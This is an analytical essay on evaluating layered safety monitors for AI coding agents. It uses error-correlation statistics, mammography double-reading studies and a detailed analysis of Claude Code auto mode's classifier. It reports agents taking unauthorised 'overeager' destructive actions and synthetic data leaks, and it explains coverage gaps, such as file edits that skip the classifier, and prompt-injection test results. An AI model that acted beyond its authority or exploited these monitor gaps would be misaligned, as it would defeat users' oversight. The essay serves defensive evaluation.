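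Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. However, 27 of the 48 programs never failed on their own, so any trio with at least two of them always had a correct majority. This accounts for 10,296 of the trios that never failed, so most of them succeeded because of their flawless members rather than because flawed programs failed on different cases.

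### Measuring the overlap between two layers

For two particular layers, an evaluator does not need to know how hard each case is. If the layers' miss rates are m₁ and m₂, then:

joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂ + c

Here c is the covariance between the layers' misses. Vacek (1985) introduced this term for pairs of diagnostic tests that are dependent among diseased patients. For the invented filter and monitor, c is 7% − 3%, or four percentage points. Compared with independent misses, the overlap lowers the union rule's recall by c and raises the confirmation rule's recall by the same amount. Harmless cases have a separate covariance, which determines how many false alarms the layers share.

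Researchers often report the correlation coefficient ρ instead. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this version of the formula:

joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

For the filter and the monitor, ρ is 0.28. The same coefficient can describe very different amounts of overlap, depending on how often each layer misses. At this value, two layers that each miss 40% of bad cases jointly miss about 23%, or 1.4 times the rate expected if their misses were independent. Two layers that each miss 5% jointly miss 1.6%, more than six times the expected rate.

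### Shared errors of language models

Gorbett and colleagues used their formula to study pairs of language models judging the same claims. In this setting, a joint miss is a false claim that both models accept. They tested 15 models with publicly available weights, first by reading each model's yes-or-no answer and then with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. With both methods set to accept equally many claims, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims when judged by their answers and 9.1% when judged by probes. Yet the probes' errors were, if anything, slightly more correlated (0.28 compared with 0.25), so choosing the method with the lower correlation would have meant more joint misses. The probes shared fewer errors because they made fewer errors overall. The joint miss rate expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part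 due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

The probes still missed many of the same false claims. Although they rejected roughly 80% of false claims overall, the less accurate probe in a pair rejected only about 40% of those that the more accurate one had accepted. This conditional recall is about half the probe's stand-alone recall. Larger groups may also be less varied than their size suggests. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine frontier models, acting as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

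Choosing models from different families did little to reduce joint misses in Gorbett and colleagues' tests. With one kind of probe, it lowered the correlation between probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint misses fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, pairs from different families had slightly more joint misses than pairs from the same family, 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a difference in family is a poor guide to how a particular pair will perform.

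An earlier and much larger comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), also found shared errors in multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard and 42% on the larger one. Picking wrong answers at random would have produced 33% and 13%. When more accurate models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures.

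These figures measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They are not joint miss rates, which measure how often both models miss the same case. If two monitors can only answer "bad" or "harmless", they agree on every joint miss by definition, because each can miss a bad case only by answering "harmless".

In the 2024 study *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, all 37 models failed the same 160 questions, out of more than 12,000. Even if each model had got 80% of the questions wrong, we would expect all 37 to fail only about three of the same questions if their errors were independent. Some of the 160 may have errors in their answer keys, which would cause correct answers to be marked wrong. Evaluators of monitors have the same problem when someone has labelled a harmless case as bad, so they should first check the labels of the cases that every layer missed.

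### Likely shared causes

The most obvious reason for two monitors to miss the same cases is that they share a base model. Kim and colleagues found that, on the larger leaderboard, a shared architecture raised agreement on errors by about eight percentage points and a shared company by about seven, other things being equal. Shared training data is another likely cause. Companies train on much of the same public text, which could explain why accurate models from different companies make the same mistakes, although Kim and colleagues did not test this directly.

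Monitors can also share a definition of what is bad. Ron and colleagues traced some of the failures their programs shared to an ambiguous passage in the specification, which every agent had received verbatim. If a developer gives several monitors the same instructions, and these leave out a kind of harm, all the monitors may miss it, even if different companies built the models.

Finally, monitors may miss the same cases because they share inputs. The Anthropic records that omitted subagent calls would have hidden those calls from every monitor reading them. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that joint failures were associated with shared inputs.

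### Counting joint misses

A developer who calls its layers diverse is usually describing how it built them. Littlewood and colleagues' 2001 review distinguishes between differences in how teams develop programs, in the finished programs, and in when the programs fail. Only the last kind makes a system more reliable, and the first two do not guarantee it. Civil aviation guidelines at the time required companies to demonstrate any specific benefit they claimed from diverse software. Airbus used such software on several airliners, but their certification did not depend on it.

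Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, found that the average correlation between AI monitors hardly predicted how much combining them helped. With three or more layers, even a complete list of pairwise correlations can leave the combined recall unknown. Here are two invented systems, each tested on 100 bad cases.

| Layers that miss the case | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 25 | 0 |
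| Two of the three | 0 | 75 (25 for each pair) |
| Only one | 75 (25 for each layer) | 0 |
| None | 0 | 25 |
| **Combined recall, union rule** | **75%** | **100%** |

In both systems, every layer misses 50 cases and every pair of layers jointly misses 25, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet system C misses a quarter of the bad cases and system D misses none. Eckhardt and Lee had similar doubts about using one correlation coefficient to describe joint failures, since the chance of a shared failure probably varies from input to input.

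Developers should publish the number of bad cases in the test and the number that every layer missed. A count for every pattern of catches and misses would be better, because readers could then calculate each layer's recall. This takes four numbers for two layers and eight for three. Separate counts for each kind of attack would also show whether the whole system's recall depends on the mix of cases.

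Good systems have few joint misses, so measuring their rate takes a large test. If a test of 100 bad cases produces no joint misses, the true rate could still be about 3% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Littlewood and colleagues calculate in their review that a safety system must handle about 4,600 demands without failure to give 99% confidence that it fails no more than once in 1,000. Multiplying the layers' miss rates requires fewer test cases, but it gives the joint miss rate only if the layers miss cases independently. For example, a few hundred cases might establish that each of two layers misses about 3%. The product is 0.09%, which is below one in 1,000, but the joint miss rate is 3% if both layers miss the same cases.

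## Experiments that test two layers on the same cases

To count the bad cases that every layer missed, an evaluator has to run every layer on every bad case, which statisticians call a paired design. With two layers, the evaluator collects cases known to be bad and runs both layers on each one, without giving either layer the other's verdict. Each case then falls into one of four groups: both layers caught it, only the first did, only the second did, or neither did. Those four counts are enough to calculate stand-alone recall, conditional recall, added recall and combined recall under either rule.

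Testing two layers on different cases only narrows their combined recall to a range. If Anthropic had tested its paid testers and its classifier on different sets of dangerous commands and got the same recalls, 13.6% and 89%, combined recall under the union rule could have been anywhere from 89% to 100%. Because both judged the same commands, we know it was 89.6%.

When the cases are an agent's actions and the first layer blocks one, the agent tries something else, so the second layer judges a different case. Evaluators can avoid this by running every layer over stored transcripts, or by recording verdicts without acting on them. Each layer should also get the material it would get in real use. For example, a reviewer who normally sees a one-line request for permission shouldn't get the full transcript in the test.

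### McNemar's test

The standard statistical test for paired counts comes from the psychologist Quinn McNemar, who published it in 1947. It asks whether two layers have the same recall. Cases on which the layers agree can't show which of them is better, so the test uses only the disagreements. Let b be the number of bad cases that only the first layer caught and c the number that only the second caught. If the two recalls are equal, each disagreement is as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The test statistic is

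(b − c)² / (b + c)

and it exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time when the recalls are equal. With fewer than about 25 disagreements, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability directly.

For the invented filter and monitor, b is 8 and c is 13. A set of 21 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about 38% of the time. The test on 100 bad actions therefore can't establish that the monitor (85% recall) is really better than the filter (80%).

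The same design can compare two versions of one layer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Claude Code's classifier on synthetic attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. On a second set of attacks, which Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. At the first two rates, if the old version missed 12 of 100 attacks, the new one would catch about six of those 12 but miss about two of the other 88. Someone who saw only the miss rates would see a clear improvement and wouldn't know to examine the two attacks that the new version had started to miss.

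### A thousand people and a classifier

Anthropic hired its 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study tested whether they would refuse a dangerous command. Only the text of the request changed, so nothing harmful ran when a tester approved the dangerous command.

Anthropic published both totals and both kinds of disagreement, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

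| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

McNemar's statistic is (800 − 6)² / 806, or about 782, so the classifier's recall was higher beyond reasonable doubt. But the test doesn't measure how well the two layers would work together. If both layers had caught the 110 commands they missed in common, the statistic would still be 782, but combined recall would be 100%.

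The scores for each layer are more informative.

| | Testers | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone recall | 13.6% | 89.0% |
| Conditional recall on the other's catches | 14.6% (137 of 937) | 95.8% (137 of 143) |
| Conditional recall on the other's misses | 5.2% (6 of 116) | 87.9% (800 of 910) |
| Added recall under the union rule | 0.6 points | 76.0 points |

Anthropic did not deploy the testers and the classifier as one system, so the added and combined recalls are calculations from its counts.

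If the classifier and the human testers had missed commands independently, combined recall would have been 90.5%, less than one percentage point above the actual 89.6%. Assuming independence therefore barely changes the combined figure, but it greatly overstates what the human layer adds. Independent testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, adding 1.5 points of recall. The actual testers caught six, adding 0.6 points. The misses are only weakly correlated (about 0.09), but human review would have added so little even under independence that this weak correlation removed more than half of its contribution.

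The testers caught only six of the classifier's 116 misses, so both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11% for the testers' recall on those misses, and from about 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points for their added recall. These intervals assume that the 1,053 results are independent, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't state how many different commands the study used. If many testers saw the same command, the 116 misses may come from only a few commands, and a different selection of commands could have given quite different counts.

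The people's recall poses a similar problem. Each person faced one dangerous command, so a recall of 13.6% could mean that everybody refuses about one such command in seven, or that one person in seven reads carefully and refuses nearly all of them while the rest approve whatever appears. A careful reviewer would give a company a useful second layer only in the second case. Testing each person on several commands would distinguish the two cases, but some people would guess the study's purpose after the first command.

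The testers' recall also depended on how long they had been working. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The early and late rates come from different testers, because nobody saw more than one dangerous command. If the classifier missed the same share of human catches late in a session (6 of 143), human review would add only about 0.2 percentage points to recall there. Agents are most useful in long sessions, so the late figure may matter more than the average.

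The main reason for caution is that a company was testing its own product and published the results in the post announcing that the classifier would become the default. The testers were also hired and worked in an environment set up for the study. People with their own files at stake might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, although most of those are probably harmless. A dangerous command that suddenly replaces an ordinary one may also be easier for either layer to notice than a mistake an agent works its way towards, because it looks more out of place. The study gives good evidence that this kind of human review is weak and adds little to the classifier, but the exact figures are much less certain.

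### Two readers for every mammogram

Paired counts are scarce for AI monitors but routine in breast screening. Outside the United States, most screening programmes have two readers examine every mammogram. Some use the union rule and call a woman back for further tests if either reader sees something suspicious.

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 mammograms from a Dutch screening programme in which two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing the other's verdict. The first reader found 616 cancers and the second found 82 more, for a total of 698. Adding the second reader raised false alarms from 2,312 to 2,842. The count of 82 excludes any of the first 616 cancers that the second reader also found.

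Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) used an AI system as the third reader in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. At a hospital in Stockholm, two radiologists and the AI each judged the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing the others' verdicts. If any of them flagged an image, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) did much the same with a different AI system and 15,356 women in Germany in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

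| Cancers found by | Stockholm | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| The AI and at least one radiologist | 227 | 92 |
| Only the AI | 19 | 10 |
| Only the radiologists | 23 | 13 |
| Any reader | 269 | 115 |

In both studies, the AI alone found nearly as many cancers as the two radiologists together (246 compared with 250, and 102 compared with 105). The AI and the radiologists missed different cancers, so combining them found more than either did alone. In Anthropic's study, by contrast, one layer accounted for nearly all the detections.

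In the Stockholm data, the first radiologist and the AI together found 261 cancers, and the second radiologist found eight more. The AI also found 19 that both radiologists missed, more than twice as many. In Germany, an average radiologist found 88 cancers alone, 105 with another radiologist, and about 111 with the AI instead. Part of the AI's advantage is that it found more cancers than the average radiologist did, so these figures don't prove that a different kind of reader is better than a second reader of the same kind.

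The counts give every cancer equal weight, though doctors would consider some more important than others. Nine of the ten cancers that only the AI found in Germany were invasive, and all nine had features associated with slow growth. Of the 13 that only the radiologists found, four were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Lehnen and colleagues warn that these numbers are too small for firm conclusions, but the example shows why a developer should look at the cases in each cell of the table as well as the counts. A monitor that adds little recall may still be worth keeping if the few attacks that only it catches are the most damaging ones.

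The table counts a cancer only if the later discussion also led to a recall, so the counts reflect that discussion as well as the first readers' verdicts. When only the AI had flagged an image, the radiologists in the discussion knew that two colleagues had found nothing suspicious. Dembrower and colleagues think this made the radiologists more likely to dismiss the flag. If so, 19 is an underestimate of the number of cancers that only the AI flagged.

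Lehnen and colleagues use McNemar's test to compare two radiologists with the same two plus the AI, and report a p-value of 0.002. Under the union rule, the larger group finds everything the smaller group finds, so disagreements can go only one way. The p-value therefore depends only on the number of extra catches. Ten extra catches give twice ½ to the tenth power, or 0.002, and six give 0.03, still below the usual threshold of 0.05. By that standard, Anthropic's testers would provide a statistically significant improvement on the classifier. If the cases really are bad, a single extra catch proves that a layer adds something, so the developer should report how much it adds.

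### Cancers that every reader missed

Both tables of AI results lack a fourth cell, the cancers that every reader missed. Women whom no reader flagged had no further tests, so neither study could count their cancers. Dembrower and colleagues therefore compare detection rates and explain that their trial cannot give any reader's recall. Lehnen and colleagues calculate recall using the 115 cancers found as the total. This gives the two radiologists and the AI a combined recall of 100%, however many cancers all three missed. Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that their follow-up was too short to find the missed cancers, and note that Germany's screening programme as a whole had detected only about 70% of cancers in earlier years.

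A developer can make the same mistake by testing monitors on past incidents. If the incidents were discovered because one of the monitors flagged them, the combined recall on that test will be close to 100%, and each monitor's stand-alone recall will also be too high.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) show how much difference this makes. They ran Google's AI on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service and followed the women for 39 months. When only the 876 cancers found by screening counted as bad cases, the AI's recall was 91.3%. Also counting the 1,125 cancers found later reduced it to 54.1%. The first human reader's recall on this larger set was 43.7%.

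Follow-up also makes it possible to check whether readers miss the same cancers. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, analysed the records of 487,118 Norwegian women, each with two independent readers. Of the cancers found through screening, both readers had flagged 2,327 and only one had flagged 697. Another 735 came to light within two years in women whom both readers had passed. (A further 176 came to light after at least one reader had flagged the image and a later step had cleared the woman. I leave these out because the counts don't fully show which readers had flagged them.)

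On these numbers, an average reader catches 71% of cancers and the pair catches 80%. If the two readers' misses were independent, the pair would catch 92%. When one reader misses a cancer, the other catches it only 32% of the time, less than half the usual rate. The results from the Dutch programme are almost the same. When the total includes the 162 cancers that appeared before the next screening and six found when mammographers raised concerns, the first reader caught 71% of cancers and the second caught 33% of those the first had missed.

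However, some of those later cancers could not have been seen on the earlier mammogram. Martiniussen and colleagues report that reviewers who know the diagnosis and look at that mammogram again can see only 20% to 25% of them. If we count just a quarter of the Norwegian 735 as joint misses, an average reader catches 83% of cancers, and about 65% of those that the other reader missed. The misses still overlap, but much less. Evaluators of monitors must similarly decide whether attacks that leave no trace in the transcript count as bad cases. If they do, every transcript-reading monitor shares those misses, and if not, recall covers only attacks that a monitor could have noticed.

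A randomised trial avoids some of these problems but gives no paired table. In the Swedish MASAI trial, one group of women had ordinary double reading. In the other, an AI system chose whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. HealthDay's *AI assisted mammograms catch more hard to detect breast cancers* reports that screening found 81% of cancers in the AI group and 74% in the double-reading group. That is good evidence for the system as a whole, but the groups contained different women, so nobody can count the cancers that the AI alone would have found, or that it missed and a radiologist caught.

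A trial like MASAI measures how people behave when they know about the other layer, which a blinded comparison can't. Coolen and colleagues concede that a radiologist might read differently without a second reader as a safety net. Similarly, the testers in Anthropic's table might have been even less careful if they had known that a classifier was also checking the commands, in which case the real combination would do slightly worse than the calculated one. A developer would ideally run both kinds of test, a paired one to see which layer the recall comes from and a trial of the complete system to check the calculated recall.

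### People miss more when targets are rare

A layer can also change how the next one performs by changing how often bad cases reach it. If Anthropic's classifier had screened the commands first, the testers would have faced 116 dangerous ones instead of 1,053. Psychologists have good evidence that people miss a larger share of bad cases when they are rarer.

In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for a target that was present in either 50% or 1% of them. They missed 7% of targets when the target was common and 30% when it was rare, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have since found the same effect in searches for letters, driving hazards, weapons in luggage and signs of disease in medical images.

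This could happen because people become worse at telling targets from everything else, or because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate the two explanations. They found no reliable change in people's ability to discriminate, but a large shift of about 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "absent".

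To see what such a shift does, suppose that the strength of the evidence each image gives the observer follows a bell curve, with a higher average when a target is present. The observer reports a target when the evidence passes a threshold. Raising the miss rate from 7% to 30% requires raising the threshold by 0.95 standard deviations. If the observer had been raising false alarms on 5% of the empty images, the same change would cut that to about 0.5%. When almost every image is empty, the higher threshold can increase the number of correct answers, which is one reason the habit is hard to break.

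The average effect is probably somewhat exaggerated. Caruso and colleagues found signs that small studies with striking results were more likely to get published, and they could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. The shift was also larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right, which seldom happens in screening. Somebody approving an agent's commands gets partial feedback, since usually nothing visibly goes wrong after an approval. However, experts were not reliably less affected than novices, and most experiments had targets in 2% to 5% of images, while bad cases in real agent traffic are likely to be much rarer.

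Rarer targets may be far easier to miss. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. All the items were in the same game, so players had adjusted to how common each one was. A reviewer who often sees agents delete the wrong files might stay alert to deletions and still miss the first agent that copies data to an outside server.

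The effect also appears among professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half of the images showed cancer. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the clinic than in the session. Harder cases can't explain the difference because the cancers were the same, but a special reading session differs from daily work in other ways.

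This may partly explain why Anthropic's testers caught fewer commands late in a session, after they had seen 50 or more requests with nothing plainly dangerous among them. But tiredness or boredom would produce the same decline, and the study did not vary how common dangerous commands were. Inattention may also be part of why people miss rare targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 60 people, attributes most of these misses to attention drifting from the task.

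Adding a second person may not reduce misses of rare cases. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried making to the task, including slowing responses and having two people search together. The only change that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer, and it also increased false alarms. Separate reviewers might do better than people searching together, who are not independent layers. But reviewers who all know that bad cases are rare have a common reason to miss the same ones.

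If half of the transcripts in a test set are bad, reviewers will therefore probably have higher recall on the test than in their daily work. The test should keep bad cases about as rare as they are in the reviewers' normal queue, but this requires a lot of reading. At a base rate of 1%, a reviewer has to read 10,000 transcripts to judge 100 bad ones. Anthropic avoided most of that reading by showing one dangerous command to each of a thousand people, but few companies have a thousand reviewers.

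## Stage-by-stage tests of deployed systems

Automated layers are much easier to test than people, because a developer can replay thousands of stored actions through a classifier and, if it works in stages, record what each stage did with each action. The most useful published example is Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering report from March 2026. Auto mode is the setting that switches on Claude Code's two-stage classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced it as a research preview on 24 March, and it is now the default.

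### How auto mode routes an action

Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead immediately, and so do actions that the user's own rules allow. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control, which records changes to the code. The classifier examines everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

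The classifier's coverage depends partly on what users have chosen to allow. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 5% of command-line users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules that were almost as broad. Auto mode suspends such rules because otherwise the classifier would never examine the commands that can do the most damage. Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to suspend is bound to be incomplete.

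In March, the classifier's fast stage and reasoning stage both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. They differed only in the final instruction, which was to err on the side of blocking for the fast stage and to think the case through for the reasoning stage. Any action the reasoning stage clears goes ahead, so the pair follows the confirmation rule.

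### What the reasoning stage saves and loses

Anthropic tested the stages on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, which gave the false-positive rate. The second was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude tried to do something dangerous beyond what the user had authorised. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders.

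| | Harmless real actions flagged | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| After the fast stage | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| After both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage's conditional recall can be calculated from the two lower rows. Of the 1,000 synthetic leaks, the fast stage flagged 982 and the full classifier blocked 943, so the reasoning stage confirmed 943 of 982, or 96%. For the overeager actions, the same division gives 83% ÷ 93.4%, or about 89%. If all 10,000 real tool calls were harmless, the reasoning stage cut false alarms by 95%, from 850 to 40.

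That is a good trade for most users, but it also means the reasoning stage causes most of the misses. It wrongly cleared 39 of the 57 synthetic leaks that got through, and it accounts for about ten of the 17 percentage points missed among the overeager actions. Even a perfect fast stage could recover at most 6.6 of those points, but a developer who knew only the final 17% miss rate might still try to make that stage more sensitive.

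The table also puts bounds on the recall the reasoning stage would have alone. That stage examined all the overeager actions except the 6.6% that the fast stage missed, and it confirmed 83% of the total, so its stand-alone recall must lie between 83% and about 90%. By the same argument, its recall on the synthetic leaks lies between 94.3% and 96.1%. Putting the fast filter first therefore lowered recall by at most 6.6 points, and not at all if the reasoning stage would have missed the same actions. That is quite possible, since both stages use the same model and read the same transcript.

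These estimates are imprecise because the test set has only 52 overeager actions. The whole system missed nine of them, or 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The fast stage's 6.6% miss rate doesn't correspond to any whole number of misses (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%), so it may be an average over several runs. If the fast stage missed three or four, the reasoning stage confirmed 43 of the remaining 49 or 48, and its true recall on overeager actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 95%.

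The synthetic set gives a much tighter interval for the full classifier's miss rate, about 4% to 7%, but Anthropic generated those cases itself. The classifier missed real actions three times as often, and although there were only 52 of them, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The synthetic result alone, though more precise, would have given readers a worse idea of how the classifier handles Claude's own mistakes.

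The real actions are not a random sample either. Each was included because an employee refused it or because someone or something flagged it afterwards, so dangerous actions that went unnoticed are missing. Anthropic also tuned the fast stage on these actions, aiming for higher recall than the reasoning stage had, so the 6.6% probably makes the fast stage look better than it is.

Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The engineering report does not separate the fast stage's misses from the reasoning stage's, so readers can't tell whether more careful reasoning made this mistake more or less common.

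More importantly, Anthropic gives no coverage figure for dangerous actions and does not explain whether the 10,000 real tool calls include reads and edits that skip the classifier. If they do, the false-positive rate on the actions the classifier examines is higher than 0.4%.

Another layer of auto mode scans tool outputs for hidden instructions and warns the agent about them. Anthropic argues that getting past both this scanner and the classifier is much harder for an attacker than getting past either one. That seems likely, because the classifier never reads the text that fooled the agent. But the engineering report gives no recall for the scanner and no count of attacks that both layers missed.

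### A test that counted the unexamined actions

In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues published *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which they describe as the first independent evaluation of auto mode. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: cancelling jobs, restarting services, clearing out stored files and deleting old branches of code. The requests varied in how precisely they named a target, how much a mistake could affect and how high the stakes were. For each request, the researchers listed what the agent was authorised to change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then carried out the requests and took 253 actions that changed something, 142 of which went beyond its authority.

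The table shows what happened to them. The counts for authorised actions follow from the percentages in the paper.

| | Unsafe actions | Authorised actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped the classifier | 51 | 42 | 93 |
| Examined and blocked | 27 | 22 | 49 |
| Examined and allowed | 64 | 47 | 111 |
| Total | 142 | 111 | 253 |

The classifier examined 91 of the 142 unsafe actions, a coverage of 64%. It blocked 27 of those 91, so its recall on the actions it examined was 30%. Combined recall was therefore 64% × 30% = 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13% to 26%.

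Splitting the overall figure into coverage and classifier recall shows that the classifier was the bigger problem, which readers can't tell from the 19% alone. A perfect classifier with the same coverage would have caught 64% of the unsafe actions. Sending every action to the existing classifier would have caught about 30%, assuming it judged file edits as well as it judged commands.

The 51 unexamined actions were edits inside the project folder. The test environment had stand-ins for the usual command-line tools, and when the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it often edited the files that recorded the system's state. Auto mode missed 93% of unsafe actions in the stored-file tasks, where this happened most, and 53% in the job-cancelling tasks, where the agent found the command more often.

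More worryingly, the classifier blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it examined and 32% of the authorised ones (22 of 69), so a block on these tasks was no evidence that an action was unsafe. The comparison is a little unfair to the classifier, because an agent may retry a legitimate command that was blocked, and each retry adds another false alarm. Still, the classifier showed no sign of distinguishing the two groups. It was stricter with both when the stakes were higher. The false-positive rate rose from 9.2% on the low-risk tasks to 34.8% on the high-risk ones, where auto mode still missed 74.7% of unsafe actions.

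Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier was responding to the size of an operation rather than to who had authorised it. It rarely flagged the deletion of one specific branch belonging to a colleague, but more often flagged the deletion of several at once. The mix of tasks explains part of this pattern. Such mistakes are hard to avoid with this design, because a classifier that can't read tool outputs often can't find out who owns a branch.

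### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of dangerous actions, while Ji and colleagues reported that it missed 81%. Only part of this difference comes from actions that auto mode did not examine, since it still missed 70% of the dangerous actions it did examine. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of test cases, so neither result refutes the other.

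Ji and colleagues deliberately wrote requests that left the limits of the agent's authority unclear. They also chose work in which a file edit could do the same harm as a command, a situation that is common in some jobs and rare in others. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary sessions in which someone had noticed a problem. Ji and colleagues' set therefore contains more borderline cases than everyday work does, and Anthropic's probably contains too few. Ji and colleagues also counted any change outside the authorised list as unsafe, even a small one that Anthropic might not have thought dangerous enough to label.

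Ji and colleagues warn against applying their result to ordinary traffic. They ran each request once, with one agent model. Another Claude model judged the actions, but its labels agreed well with a human's on a sample of 50. Reversing the six disputed labels would have moved the miss rate only to 79.6%. Their main figures also treat the classifier's two stages as one, so they don't show whether the fast stage or the reasoning stage let through each of the 64 unsafe actions that the classifier allowed.

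On other workloads, the system's recall is still the share of dangerous actions that reach the classifier multiplied by the classifier's recall on those actions. If 36% of dangerous actions skip a classifier with the 83% recall that Anthropic measured, the system will catch only 53% of all dangerous actions. Anthropic's table and Ji and colleagues' counts measure different things, so a complete report on auto mode would need both.

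### What later versions changed

Anthropic has revised the classifier substantially since April. It now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*, part of the product's documentation as of late November 2026. It has a rule, close to what Ji and colleagues tested, against deleting resources that Claude did not create in the session and that the user did not name. Before a command that could discard work, the classifier receives information on whether the project has uncommitted changes. A user's permission must also name the specific thing that makes an action dangerous, such as the branch whose history the agent will overwrite. This rule targets the mistake behind most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March.

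The coverage gap remains because the classifier still skips edits inside the working folder, except for edits to a list of protected paths. Some harmful edits are now checked later, when the agent saves them to version control or uploads them. That check would have helped little in Ji and colleagues' tests, where the edit itself did the damage. Anthropic also describes a Code Mode option, in which the agent writes a program that makes several tool calls. The classifier examines the program once before it runs, but not the calls inside it, so anyone testing this option has to decide again what counts as one case.

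None of these changes came with a new table of results by stage. In the August tests, the whole classifier missed 7% of Apollo's attacks and 11% of the dangerous commands in the study of paid testers. In November, *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reran Ji and colleagues' 128 tasks on a much newer version of Claude Code and on two rival agents. It describes the same two-stage design and reports that checkers do better when given an explicit statement of what the user has authorised.

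Another result from August shows that a whole-system score can reveal little about a layer. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions in web pages and other material could take over a coding agent, using 72 scenarios run ten times each. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded. But with every safeguard off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. Auto mode had almost no successful attacks to stop, so the perfect score is mostly evidence of the agents' own resistance.

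The same test is more informative about OpenAI's Codex. Running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave in to 19.03% of attacks with full access and 5.83% with its own automatic reviewer on. The reviewer therefore cut successful attacks by about 69%. Claude Code had the better combined result, but nobody can tell from these numbers which company has the better reviewing layer. (OpenAI had also released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published.)

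### A probe in front of a classifier

Two papers from January 2026 describe cascades, in which a layer that uses little compute selects the cases that a more compute-intensive layer examines. In both, the first layer uses probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Both cascades look for people misusing a chatbot, so a bad case here is a prompt or a conversation rather than an agent's action.

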